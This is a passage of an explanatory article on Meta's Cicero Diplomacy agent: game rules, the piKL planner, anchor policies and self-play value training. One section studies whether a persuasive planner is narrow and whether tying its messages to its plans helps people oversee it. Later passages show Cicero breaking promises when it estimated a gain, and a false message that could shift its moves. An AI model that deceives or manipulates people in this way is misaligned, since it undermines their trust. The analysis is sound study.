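# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI: how its planner worked with people and how far it was narrow

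## The game of Diplomacy and the parts of Cicero

Cicero is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in written English. Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described its design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* that December. Earlier landmark programs had mastered chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent has no value. In Diplomacy, a player who cannot cooperate rarely does well, so Cicero had to find partners among strangers, agree exact moves with them and allow for the chance that they would break the agreement. In an online league, it finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

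### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a power can keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it held at the end of the last autumn turn. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other twelve centres start unowned, and the early turns are largely a contest for them. Once they are taken, a power can grow only by taking centres from another.

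Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. On each turn the players talk, then secretly write an order for every unit they own, then reveal all the orders at once. There are no dice. An order tells one unit to hold its place, to move to an adjacent region, to support another unit or, for fleets only, to carry an army across water. An action is a player's full set of orders for a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a paper on the "no-press" variant in which players cannot talk and only submit orders, puts the maximum at 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each. That gives one player about 10²⁴ possible actions on a single turn, too many for a program to list.

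All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a region at a time. Suppose a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy, where a German army is holding. The two sides are equal, so the attack fails and neither army moves. In the rulebook's version of this case, a second French army, in Gascony, gives up its own move to support the attack, which then has a strength of two and forces the German army out of Burgundy. But if a German army in Munich supports the one in Burgundy, the defence also has a strength of two, and a tie leaves the defender in place. Unless France has a third unit within reach, it now needs another country's help. The rules let a unit support any country's units, so an English army in Belgium could support the French attack, which would then succeed by three to two.

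The English order has to match the French move exactly. Support for Marseilles to Burgundy fails if the army in Marseilles goes somewhere else. All orders are revealed at the same time, so the two players have to agree on the details beforehand, in conversation. They also need a reason to help each other. *The Game of Diplomacy*, an introduction for players, treats this as the paradox at the root of all strategy: each player faces six others and cannot reach 18 centres without help, yet everyone who might help also wants to win.

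Players may say anything during the talks, and nothing they say binds them. In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia tells Germany that it will move its army out of Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany has meanwhile ordered its own army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Germany's army cannot enter Prussia, so the fleet cannot enter Berlin, and Russia's lie has wasted the turn for both units. A partner may also agree to something sincerely, then change plans after talking to somebody else.

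### The format and the scoring

The board game's rulebook allows 30 minutes of negotiation before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Cicero played in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and games finished within two hours. Players exchanged private one-to-one messages without seeing each other's usernames. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

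Outright victories are uncommon, so tournaments usually set an end date and divide the points by a formula. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the rules for Cicero's games. A player who reached 18 centres took 100% of the score. Otherwise play stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years and so at most sixteen rounds of negotiation, and each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of centres held. If $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ controls, the score is

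$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. An invented final position shows the effect.

| Power | Centres | Centres squared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 100 | 42.0% |
| Turkey | 8 | 64 | 26.9% |
| England | 6 | 36 | 15.1% |
| Germany | 5 | 25 | 10.5% |
| Russia | 3 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Italy | 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Austria | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Total | 34 | 238 | 100% |

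France holds 29% of the centres and gets 42% of the score. If it took one more centre from Turkey, its share of the score would rise to almost 50%. Italy survives but scores next to nothing. Under the boxed game's rules, a draw is split equally among all the survivors, so Italy would get a sixth. Squaring therefore rewards size much more than survival. It also gives two allies a shared interest in taking a third player's centres, while leaving each a strong reason to grow at the other's expense later.

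The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or about 14.3%. *DipLLM* (2025), which tests a new agent against six copies of Cicero, uses the same formula and also takes one seventh as the score for equal performance.

### Some machine-learning terms

A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take. For Germany in a given position, it might put 60% on an action that defends Munich, 30% on one that attacks Burgundy, and spread the remaining 10% over unusual actions. A policy can be used to predict what another player will do or to choose one's own action.

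One way to get a policy is imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, receives positions from recorded games, and training adjusts those values until the network predicts well what the human players did next. Cicero's developers had 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. A network trained this way learns human conventions and blunders, as well as correlations that make no strategic sense. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a rival who writes that he is glad you agreed to move out of Paris. In the records, messages like that appear only after a real agreement, so a program that purely imitates may well leave Paris even when there was no agreement and leaving is a clear mistake.

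To detect that leaving Paris is a mistake, a program needs to estimate how good positions are. It can do this with a value function, a network that takes a board position and estimates each player's expected final score. The program can then work out the position that a combination of actions would lead to and compare it with the alternatives, without playing every line through to 1908.

Recorded games alone are poor training data for a value function, because each game has only one final result and a great deal happens between a position in 1903 and the score in 1908. Self-play, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself, supplies as many more games as the computers can run. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the right kind of self-play is also guaranteed, given enough computing power, to converge on a policy that will not lose on average in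 a balanced game, whatever the opponent does.

The guarantee no longer holds once players need to cooperate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) use language to explain why in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Agents that had only ever practised with one another would almost certainly not converge on English, so they would be useless partners for an English speaker. Such agents can also develop conventions about moves that differ from people's. An earlier agent called DORA, trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the seven-player game with anyone other than itself, even though the players did not talk. Cicero's developers therefore kept self-play close to human play by penalising the agent for moving too far from a policy learned by imitation, which they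 call the anchor policy.

A language model is a network trained on text to predict what comes next, and it writes by adding one fragment of a word at a time. Cicero's dialogue model has 2.7 billion adjustable parameters. It learned general English from internet text and then trained on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 Diplomacy games. A model trained only in this way writes what a player might plausibly have written at that point in the game. The developers wanted more than plausible messages, but nothing in this training favours messages that help the sender win.

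### One message, start to finish

In an example from the *Science* paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays Italy. Austria writes first, proposing that the two work together and asking for Italian support into Bohemia. A model trained on human games uses the board, the recent orders and the conversation to predict what each player is likely to do this turn. Cicero's strategic reasoning module, the planner, starts from that prediction and revises it repeatedly, shifting each player's policy towards actions with a higher expected score while keeping it near what people tend to do in that position. To compare actions, it simulates the positions they would lead to and applies the value function. It then chooses an action for Cicero and, from the actions Austria might realistically take, the one that would be best for Cicero. These planned actions for sender and recipient form the intent,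 which might be for Cicero to move into Bulgaria (BUL) with Austrian support. The dialogue model uses the intent, the board and the conversation to write several candidate messages, one of which is "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters remove candidates that are nonsensical, that conflict with the intent or that the planner predicts would lower Cicero's expected score. Cicero sends Austria one of the remaining messages. Austria replies that it has ordered the support, and the planner recomputes everything using that reply. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits the action it computed most recently.

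Cicero is a system of several models. Brown and colleagues list eleven kinds, seven of which run during a game. One of the seven is a bank of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense, and another decides whether to write to a given player at all. In the blitz league, each of the six conversations had its own machine, and a further machine kept the orders up to date. The link between the planner and the dialogue model matters most for what follows. During play, the planner supplies the intent for the current turn, and the dialogue model writes text to match it but does not choose Cicero's moves. This arrangement is called intent control here.

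### Two questions about the design

By Meta AI's own account, Cicero can only play Diplomacy, which seems to make it as narrow as a chess program, but it wins partly by getting people to do things. Its planner models particular people, and part of the system checks messages by their predicted effect on what the reader will do. Brown and colleagues, who developed Cicero, note that any manipulation through intents is limited to plans in a board game, but that one can imagine the same technology teaching a conversational partner a new skill or defrauding that partner of money. A commentary in Communications of the ACM relayed a friend's perhaps half-serious worry that Meta had built an AI able to manipulate people in pursuit of world domination. That reads a lot into a board-game agent, but it raises a real question about whether a planner is narrow if its means include persuading people. The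 answer depends on what "narrow" is supposed to limit, such as the objective or the knowledge of people needed to reach it.

The other question is whether tying an AI's words to its plans helps people control it. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues report that steering the dialogue through the planner let them make Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in a game where lying is common. If that is right, intent control might help keep a capable planner in check, because people could see in its messages what it was about to do. But the planner chose its plans largely for their expected score, and it could replace them after any message. It is not obvious how much the link between plans and words constrained Cicero's conduct, or whether it would restrain a planner with more harmful aims than taking territory in a board game.

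## How Cicero predicted other players and chose its orders

Cicero had to choose its orders without seeing anyone else's. Its planner first estimated a policy for each of the other six players, then looked for the action with the best expected result against those policies.

### The anchor policy

Each estimate starts from the anchor policy, which was learned by imitation. According to the supplement to the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues took BART-large, a general-purpose text model, and trained it to write Diplomacy messages before training it to predict orders. Training on messages first helped it interpret what players say to each other. The network takes in text describing the board, earlier orders, a player rating and the messages, and it outputs a list of orders in shorthand, such as "A BUD GAL", which sends the army in Budapest to Galicia.

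The network predicts the actions of all seven players, but always from one player's point of view. When Cicero plays England, the network receives only the messages that England sent or received. If Austria makes contradictory promises to England and Germany, the network can use only the promise to England in its predictions.

All of this depends on a large archive of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests off-the-shelf language models at the game, treats this dependence as a drawback of Cicero's approach and notes that later agents have tried self-play or light fine-tuning instead.

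### Why imitation was not enough

Because the anchor policy depends on messages, Cicero can adjust to a negotiation, but a false message can also mislead it. The supplement gives an example in which Cicero plays England. After England's opening, convoying an army to Norway was the natural next move, and the imitation network gave it a probability of about 94%. Russia, which strongly preferred that the army go to Belgium, then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the message raised the network's probability of a convoy to Belgium to 85%.

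This is the same error as in Meta AI's example about leaving Paris. If Cicero had simply played the most likely human action, Russia could have redirected Cicero's army with a one-line lie.

Imitation also tends to produce weak play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, discuss Maia, a chess program that learned entirely by imitation. Its strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play below their average level, except in very fast games. This is probably because strong players calculate ahead, and a network that copies their moves does not.

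DORA, the self-play agent that did poorly in seven-player games, planned without any human data and was also bad at predicting people. Its most likely order for a unit matched the human's order only 29.1% of the time. Cicero needed predictions that accounted for both habit and self-interest.

### The piKL formulas

piKL, Cicero's planning algorithm, assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues express this as a modified utility for each player $i$:

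$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The term $u_i$ is the player's expected final score on a scale from 0 to 1, which the planner gets from the value function. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

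$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies $\pi$ and $\tau$ match, and becomes large when $\pi$ gives high probability to actions that are very unlikely under $\tau$. The anchor strength, $\lambda$, sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

In an invented example, Cicero is playing Italy, and Austria has promised not to attack Venice. Given the board and the messages, the anchor policy gives an 80% probability to an Austrian action that keeps the promise and 20% to one that attacks. Attacking would raise Austria's expected score by 0.03, or three percentage points. If Austria raised its chance of attacking from 20% to 50%, it would gain 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 in expected score, and its policy would diverge from the anchor by 0.22. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the penalty would be 0.067, much more than the gain. With $\lambda$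 at 0.003, the penalty would be only 0.0007, and Austria would do better under the modified utility by attacking more often.

The best policy against fixed opponents has a simple form. On each iteration $t$, piKL computes it as

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)$ is the expected score of action $a_i$ against the other players' policies from the previous iteration. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Each action therefore starts with its anchor probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. If one action is better than another by exactly $\lambda$, its odds rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. With an anchor that gave every action the same probability, this would be close to an older model from economics, quantal response,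 in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often.

The opponents are not really fixed, however. If Austria becomes more likely to attack Venice, Italy has more reason to defend it, which makes the attack less valuable. piKL deals with this by updating everyone's policy repeatedly and keeping a running average:

$$\pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

Later iterations change the average less and less. The algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no player could improve its modified utility by changing its own policy alone. (Cicero's version had an extra term that made the early iterations less decisive, but the supplement notes that dropping it makes little difference.)

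Jacob and colleagues also tested whether people play like the result of this calculation, using 226 no-press games that they had kept out of training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy in games against six copies of that policy. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, which gave human play only a little influence, piKL scored about 5% higher than search with no anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

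The Cicero supplement goes further, citing the same work by Jacob and colleagues for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation alone in several games, including Diplomacy. Meta AI makes a similar claim in its announcement. Jacob and colleagues found that anchored search raised prediction accuracy in chess from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest Maia model, and in Go from 57.8% to 58.5% for a Go network. They found no clear improvement in no-press Diplomacy. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that piKL matched imitation's accuracy while playing much better, and none of it comes from games with conversation.

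### Players of unknown type

Cicero used a variant called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a new $\lambda$ for each player on every iteration rather than using a single value, which would treat all players as equally opportunistic. The six possible values were equally likely and ranged from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before. In their paper on Diplodocus, the team's no-press agent, Bakhtin and colleagues interpret each value as a type of player. A player with a high $\lambda$ does what people usually do in that situation, while a player with a low $\lambda$ chooses whatever scores best. The distribution represents uncertainty about which type a given opponent is.

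Applied to Austria's promise about Venice, the update formula gives these results:

| Anchor strength (λ) | Chance that Austria attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.003 | 100% |
| 0.010 | 84% |
| 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.096 | 25% |
| 0.300 | 22% |
| Average | 62% |

The anchor policy gave an attack a 20% probability, but Cicero would raise this to more than 50% after accounting for Austria's incentives. The example is much simpler than Cicero's actual calculation, with only two actions and a fixed value of 0.03 for the attack. Cicero recalculated that value as Italy's policy changed.

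A single $\lambda$ of about 0.016 would also give 62% here. Having six values helps when the attack is a blunder. Suppose attacking Venice would lose Austria 0.10 instead of gaining it 0.03. The single $\lambda$ would put the chance of an attack at about 0.05%, while the six values together would put it at 4%, because a few of the types mostly follow habit. People blunder in Diplomacy, and a planner that treated blunders as almost impossible would sometimes leave itself exposed. In the Diplodocus paper's terms, the mixture has fatter tails and may cope better with different styles of play. The team also found that it performed better in practice.

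Cicero adjusted the six values of $\lambda$ to the position. Its developers had noticed, informally, that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when the outcome is very uncertain. The planner therefore simulated 100 continuations up to the next negotiation turn and scaled $\lambda$ roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the player's estimated score. The values in the table apply when the standard deviation is about 0.05. At 0.10, they would double, and the average chance of an attack on Venice would fall from 62% to 54%. On the first turn of a game, the planner also multiplied every $\lambda$ by ten, so that it would predict and play openings about as varied as people's.

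### Reducing the choices to 35

piKL can compare only a limited number of actions. For each player, the planner first sampled 30 actions from the anchor policy. Sampling from that network is slow, and it would miss unusual actions that self-play had shown to be good. The planner therefore drew up to 1,024 more from a faster policy network, which had learned through self-play and did not receive the messages. It kept the 30 that the faster network rated most likely and used the anchor policy to score them again. Of the resulting 60 actions, the 35 with the highest anchor probability went into piKL.

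This step limits which moves Cicero can consider, and changing $\lambda$ makes no difference to an action outside the final 35. If the anchor network gave an excellent move a very low probability, given the board and the conversation, the planner might never have calculated its value.

### Predicting players in pairs

Diplodocus ran DiL-piKL for all seven players together, which works when nobody can talk. When players talk privately, the same method produces predictions that depend on information some players do not have. In an example from the supplement, Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria about a move to Venice. If the calculation also included France, France's predicted policy would adjust to a plan that France could not know about.

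Cicero therefore ran the calculation six times, once with each other player. In the run with Austria, the anchor policies for Italy and Austria were based on their conversation, the board and recent orders. On each of 256 iterations, the planner drew a value of $\lambda$ and then an action for each of the two. The faster self-play network filled in likely actions for the other five players, given those two actions. The planner then calculated the resulting position, used the value function to score it for Italy and Austria, and updated their policies. Cicero used Austria's final policy as its prediction of what Austria would do.

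Italy's policy in this calculation represented what Austria could reasonably expect from Italy, not Cicero's decision. Italy's $\lambda$ varied as well because Austria did not know what type of player it was facing. This is what Meta AI means when it says that Cicero also predicted what other players thought it would do.

Predicting the six other players separately misses any coordination among them. In another of the supplement's examples, Germany may have privately agreed to support a French move into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero cannot know which they chose, but it should expect the German support to match the French move. If it predicted the two orders independently, with even odds on Ruhr and Munich for each, the predicted orders would not match half the time.

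To restore the connection, the planner drew 1,000 joint actions, each containing one action for every other player, and gave each joint action $a$ a weight:

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the faster network's policy. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the players acted independently. Suppose the network gives 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each mismatch. If the players acted independently, each of the four would have a 25% probability, so the matches get a weight of 1.8 and the mismatches a weight of 0.2. After reweighting, France and Germany match 90% of the time. Cicero could allow for secret deals without information about any particular one because the network had learned how players' moves tend to go together.

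### Choosing Cicero's own action

With a joint prediction for the other players, $\pi_{-i}$, the planner chose the action $a_i$ that maximised

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i)$$

The first term is the action's expected score, and the second favours what a person in Cicero's position would probably do after the same conversations. When choosing Cicero's own action, the planner set $\lambda$ to 0.003, near the bottom of the range it used to predict other players, and picked one action instead of a distribution.

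Suppose instead that Cicero had promised to leave Austria alone, and that the anchor policy again gave 80% to keeping the promise and 20% to attacking. The second term would favour keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004, which is less than half a percentage point of the total score. Cicero would attack if the planner estimated a gain larger than that. Even if the anchor policy gave attacking only 1%, an estimated gain of 0.014 would be enough. With an estimated gain of 0.03, the planner predicted that Austria would attack 62% of the time, but Cicero itself would attack every time.

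By design, conversation therefore influenced Cicero's predictions of other people's actions much more than its own actions. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues say that the smaller $\lambda$ gave Cicero more freedom to depart from the most likely human action when that action was poor. According to the supplement, even this small $\lambda$ made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its dialogue when several had similar values.

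The no-press experiments give some support for predicting people with a range of values and then playing with a low one. Bakhtin and colleagues compared two versions of Diplodocus with BRBot, an agent trained to play as well as possible against a pure imitation policy. Over 50 games each in a tournament with people, the Diplodocus agents averaged 26% and 27% and BRBot averaged 23%, too small a gap to be conclusive given the margins of error. Against a varied group of other programs, the Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29% and BRBot averaged 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute BRBot's weaker results to its having learned to rely on blunders that the imitation policy predicts but real players make less often.

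A low $\lambda$ also allows play that people find strange. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, saw Diplodocus repeatedly abandon areas that human players would consider vital to defend, in order to push into areas that were easier to hold. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its moves with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, so its play was tied less closely to human play than Cicero's was. Still, his account suggests that an agent anchored to human games can play quite differently from the people in them.

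### Three replies from England

In their *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate how the parts work together with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would be better off ending. Cicero has just proposed that they stop fighting so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. They show what the planner did after three different replies.

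In one version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea, pulls back its own fleet as agreed, and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In another, England answers that France has fought it all game and cannot be trusted not to betray it. Cicero then estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack. It keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

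England's remaining reply is a friendly-looking offer to leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero, playing France, pulls its fleet back but keeps both armies in place because moving them out would make it too vulnerable. The offer could raise the anchor probability of a withdrawal, but the value function still gives the resulting position a low score.

Cicero used a player's messages to predict their moves, without separately estimating whether a message was deceptive. A promise changed the prediction to the extent that people who write such things tend to keep their word. piKL then shifted the prediction towards whatever would benefit the player who made the promise. A lie was therefore most likely to succeed when the planner did not calculate that breaking the promise would benefit the liar.

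Planning probably doesn't fully eliminate the weakness that Russia's false thank-you exposed, though the supplement says it does. Suppose that, after Russia's message, the anchor policy gave 85% to Belgium and 5% to Norway. The formula for Cicero's own action would then favour Belgium by about 0.009, so Cicero would still go to Norway if that was worth clearly more. If the two moves were close in value, the lie could change Cicero's choice. In the England example, the planner resisted a bad offer, but this was one position that the developers picked. They do not report how often it did so in real games.

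### What Cicero's model of a person contained

For each opponent, the planner listed at most 35 possible actions for the current turn and assigned each a probability. The probabilities reflected what people had done in similar situations, what would raise the opponent's expected score, and how much weight each of six types of player would give to those two factors. The conversation affected the probabilities only through the anchor policy.

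The planner used the same six types, with equal weights, for every opponent. It kept no score of anyone's reliability and had no variable for anger or a wish for revenge. If Turkey had broken three promises, for example, Cicero did not give it a lower $\lambda$. Turkey's record could still matter, because the anchor network received earlier messages and orders and might have learned that people who break promises tend to do it again.

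Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of actions for the current turn and did not consider how its messages might affect its relations with other players later in the game. If a message won Austria's support in 1903 but left Austria bitter enough to attack in 1906, Cicero could not take that later attack into account when choosing what to say.

The abstract of the *Science* paper describes Cicero as inferring players' "beliefs and intentions" from conversation. In the planner, an intention is a set of orders a player will probably submit, and a belief is what that player probably expects Cicero to order. These meanings are much narrower than the usual ones, but they cover what two players need to know about each other to attack together on the same turn.

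## What Cicero was trained to value and how far ahead it looked

Cicero's planner ranked actions by expected score, which came from the value function. The anchor policy learned to predict human orders and the dialogue model learned to write human-like messages, so neither learned to win. The faster policy network that suggested extra actions improved through self-play, but it learned which moves were good from the value function. Cicero's objective, if it had one, was its own share of the final score, as the value function estimated it.

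### The value function

According to the supplement by Brown and colleagues, the value function receives the current and previous positions, the recent orders, the season, the year and the scoring system. It returns each power's expected final score, as seven numbers that add up to 1. It never receives messages, in training or during a game. If the positions and recent orders are the same, Italy gets the same estimate whether it has a firm agreement with Austria or has just quarrelled with it.

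The archive of human games contained only about 100,000 final results, too few for such noisy data, so the developers trained the network through self-play. For each position $s$, training moves the estimate $V(s)$ towards

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))$$

Here $a$ is a joint action for all seven players, $\sigma(a)$ is its probability under the current policy, and $f(s,a)$ is the position that follows. Suppose France, on the last turn of 1908, has a 60% chance of finishing with 30% of the score and a 40% chance of finishing with 20%. The estimate of its score moves towards 26%. The estimate for the previous turn draws on that one, so over many games the final scores come to affect estimates as far back as the opening.

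The formula also shows where self-play can go wrong. A position's value depends on $\sigma$, which describes how everyone will behave from then on. If $\sigma$ describes players who don't behave like people, the estimates may be misleading for games with people, even if they are accurate for games among those players.

### Self-play with two players and with seven

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play is safe because all equilibria have the same value. A player who follows any equilibrium strategy can expect at least that value, however the opponent plays.

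*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested this with DORA, the agent trained without human data, in a version of the game with only France and Austria. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of that version, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, and none of the five came out ahead. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which players consider the harder side. Adjusting for luck in DORA's own random choices lowered its overall average from 87% to 78%.

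DORA was still beatable. An agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 86% of games against the less vulnerable of two versions. The paper's proof of convergence covers an idealised algorithm that considers every legal action and visits every position infinitely often, which no computer could do in Diplomacy.

With seven players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy offers no such protection. Suppose England and France would both gain if one of them attacked Belgium with the other's support. If everyone expects England to attack, France does best by supporting, and the reverse holds if everyone expects France to attack. Both arrangements are stable, but an agent that has learned one will fail among players who use the other. Playing more games against copies of itself would not reveal the problem, because the copies all use the same arrangement.

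To look for this effect, the researchers put one agent in games with six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier agent that planned using networks trained on human games. The researchers also trained an agent that started from human games and kept using a human-trained network to propose moves during self-play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
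|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did badly against six copies of DORA, and DORA did badly among copies of SearchBot. Two versions of DORA that differed only in the random seed used in training also did badly among copies of each other. Incompatible conventions would produce these results, whereas if DORA were simply a weak player, SearchBot should have done well against it. The agent that started from human games beat SearchBot easily but also failed among DORAs, so being stronger did not make it compatible with them.

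These opponents were all programs. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 no-press games with 62 people, each game with six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled. The researchers paid them by the hour, regardless of results, to reduce the risk of collusion. DORA, retrained with the same network design as Diplodocus, averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The two Diplodocus agents averaged about twice as much and ranked first and third. A contractor ended some of the first 80 or so games too early, and the standard errors are three to four points, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap between DORA and Diplodocus.

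Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it would have had little chance to learn about human grudges.

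Even an agent that starts from human data must be penalized throughout training for departing from human play, as Diplodocus and Cicero were. DNVI began with networks trained on human games, then improved through self-play without that penalty. Its play became less human as training went on, and it scored 15% against a varied group of programs, close to DORA's 13% and about half of what the Diplodocus agents scored.

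### Learning from coordinated moves

Diplodocus's training kept each player's policy close to human play separately, which misses how allies' orders depend on each other when players can talk. Simulating the conversations during self-play would have taken a huge amount of computation. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues instead relied on records of human moves, which already reflect the results of negotiation. A network that predicts all seven players' orders together can learn from these records how often allies' orders match, without reading any messages.

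They used such a network as a joint anchor policy, $\tau$, shared by all the players. A version of piKL called CoShar piKL ("correlated and shared") then adjusts the probability of each joint action:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

$Q_i(a_i)$ is the expected score of player $i$'s action, and $\lambda$ is the anchor strength, which was 0.03 in Cicero's training. In the earlier example, France and Germany choose between Ruhr and Munich, with a joint anchor that gives each match 45% and each mismatch 5%. Suppose choosing Munich over Ruhr raises France's expected score by 0.02 and Germany's by 0.01. The formula then raises the probability that both choose Munich from 45% to 66%, and their orders still match 91% of the time. If each player had a separate anchor that gave even odds to Ruhr and Munich, the same adjustment would leave them matching only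 53% of the time. The value function would then learn from games in which allies often failed to coordinate their attacks.

The full calculation was too large to run because 35 candidate actions for each of seven players produce 35⁷, or about 64 billion, joint actions in a single position. The developers therefore used a simplified method called Correlated Best Response, which performs only one step of CoShar piKL at a time.

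In each position, the method estimates the value of a player's action by sampling what the others would probably do. It uses these values to draw actions for each player separately, then reweights the combinations to restore the correlations between players' actions, much as the planner did during a game. The policy network takes a small training step towards the resulting sample, and the value network takes one towards the average value one turn later. The self-play game then continues with a joint action drawn from the updated calculation. Full CoShar piKL would repeat its calculation many times in every position, whereas the simplified method spreads those repetitions across training. The joint anchor stays fixed, so players are penalised if they gradually develop conventions of their own.

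The resulting value function assumes that players will keep coordinating about as well as people on webDiplomacy usually do. It can give France a lower score because its neighbours are well placed to combine against it, but the score does not reflect whether they have agreed to do so.

### Tests of the training method

Brown and colleagues tested whether joint prediction captured coordination by having six imitation agents play against one agent that used search. The six had a combined score of 47% when they chose their orders independently and 52% when they sampled their orders from the joint imitation policy, although they exchanged no messages in either case. With the policy from Cicero's self-play, their score rose to 54%.

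The researchers then compared four ways of training the value function, again in games between programs. One set of games was against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, and the other was against a mixed population of search agents that acted independently.

| How the value function learned | Score against coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human-like play, players independent | 45% | 17% |
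| Simulated human-like play, players coordinated | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play, players independent (Diplodocus) | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play, players coordinated (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

Against coordinating opponents, Cicero's method was clearly ahead, while Diplodocus's was hardly better than the two based on imitation. Among independent agents, Diplodocus's method did best. A value function trained on the assumption that players make private deals is at a disadvantage when nobody makes any. Neither method is therefore better at evaluating positions in general, but Cicero's was better suited to players who talk. The test with coordinating opponents somewhat favoured Cicero's method, since they coordinated in the way its training assumed. The developers considered it impractical to run many such tests against people.

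Another experiment replaced Cicero's self-play value function with one learned only from human games. In 280 simulated games against six imitation agents, its average score fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so self-play accounted for only about a third of Cicero's advantage over these opponents. In games against six copies of the full Cicero, the altered version scored 8.2%. These games included messages, but the opponents were programs, and the effect could differ in size with people.

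### Three horizons

How far Cicero looked ahead depended on what it was calculating. When comparing actions, the planner simulated only the current turn's orders and any retreats or adjustments that followed. It started the calculation again on the next turn.

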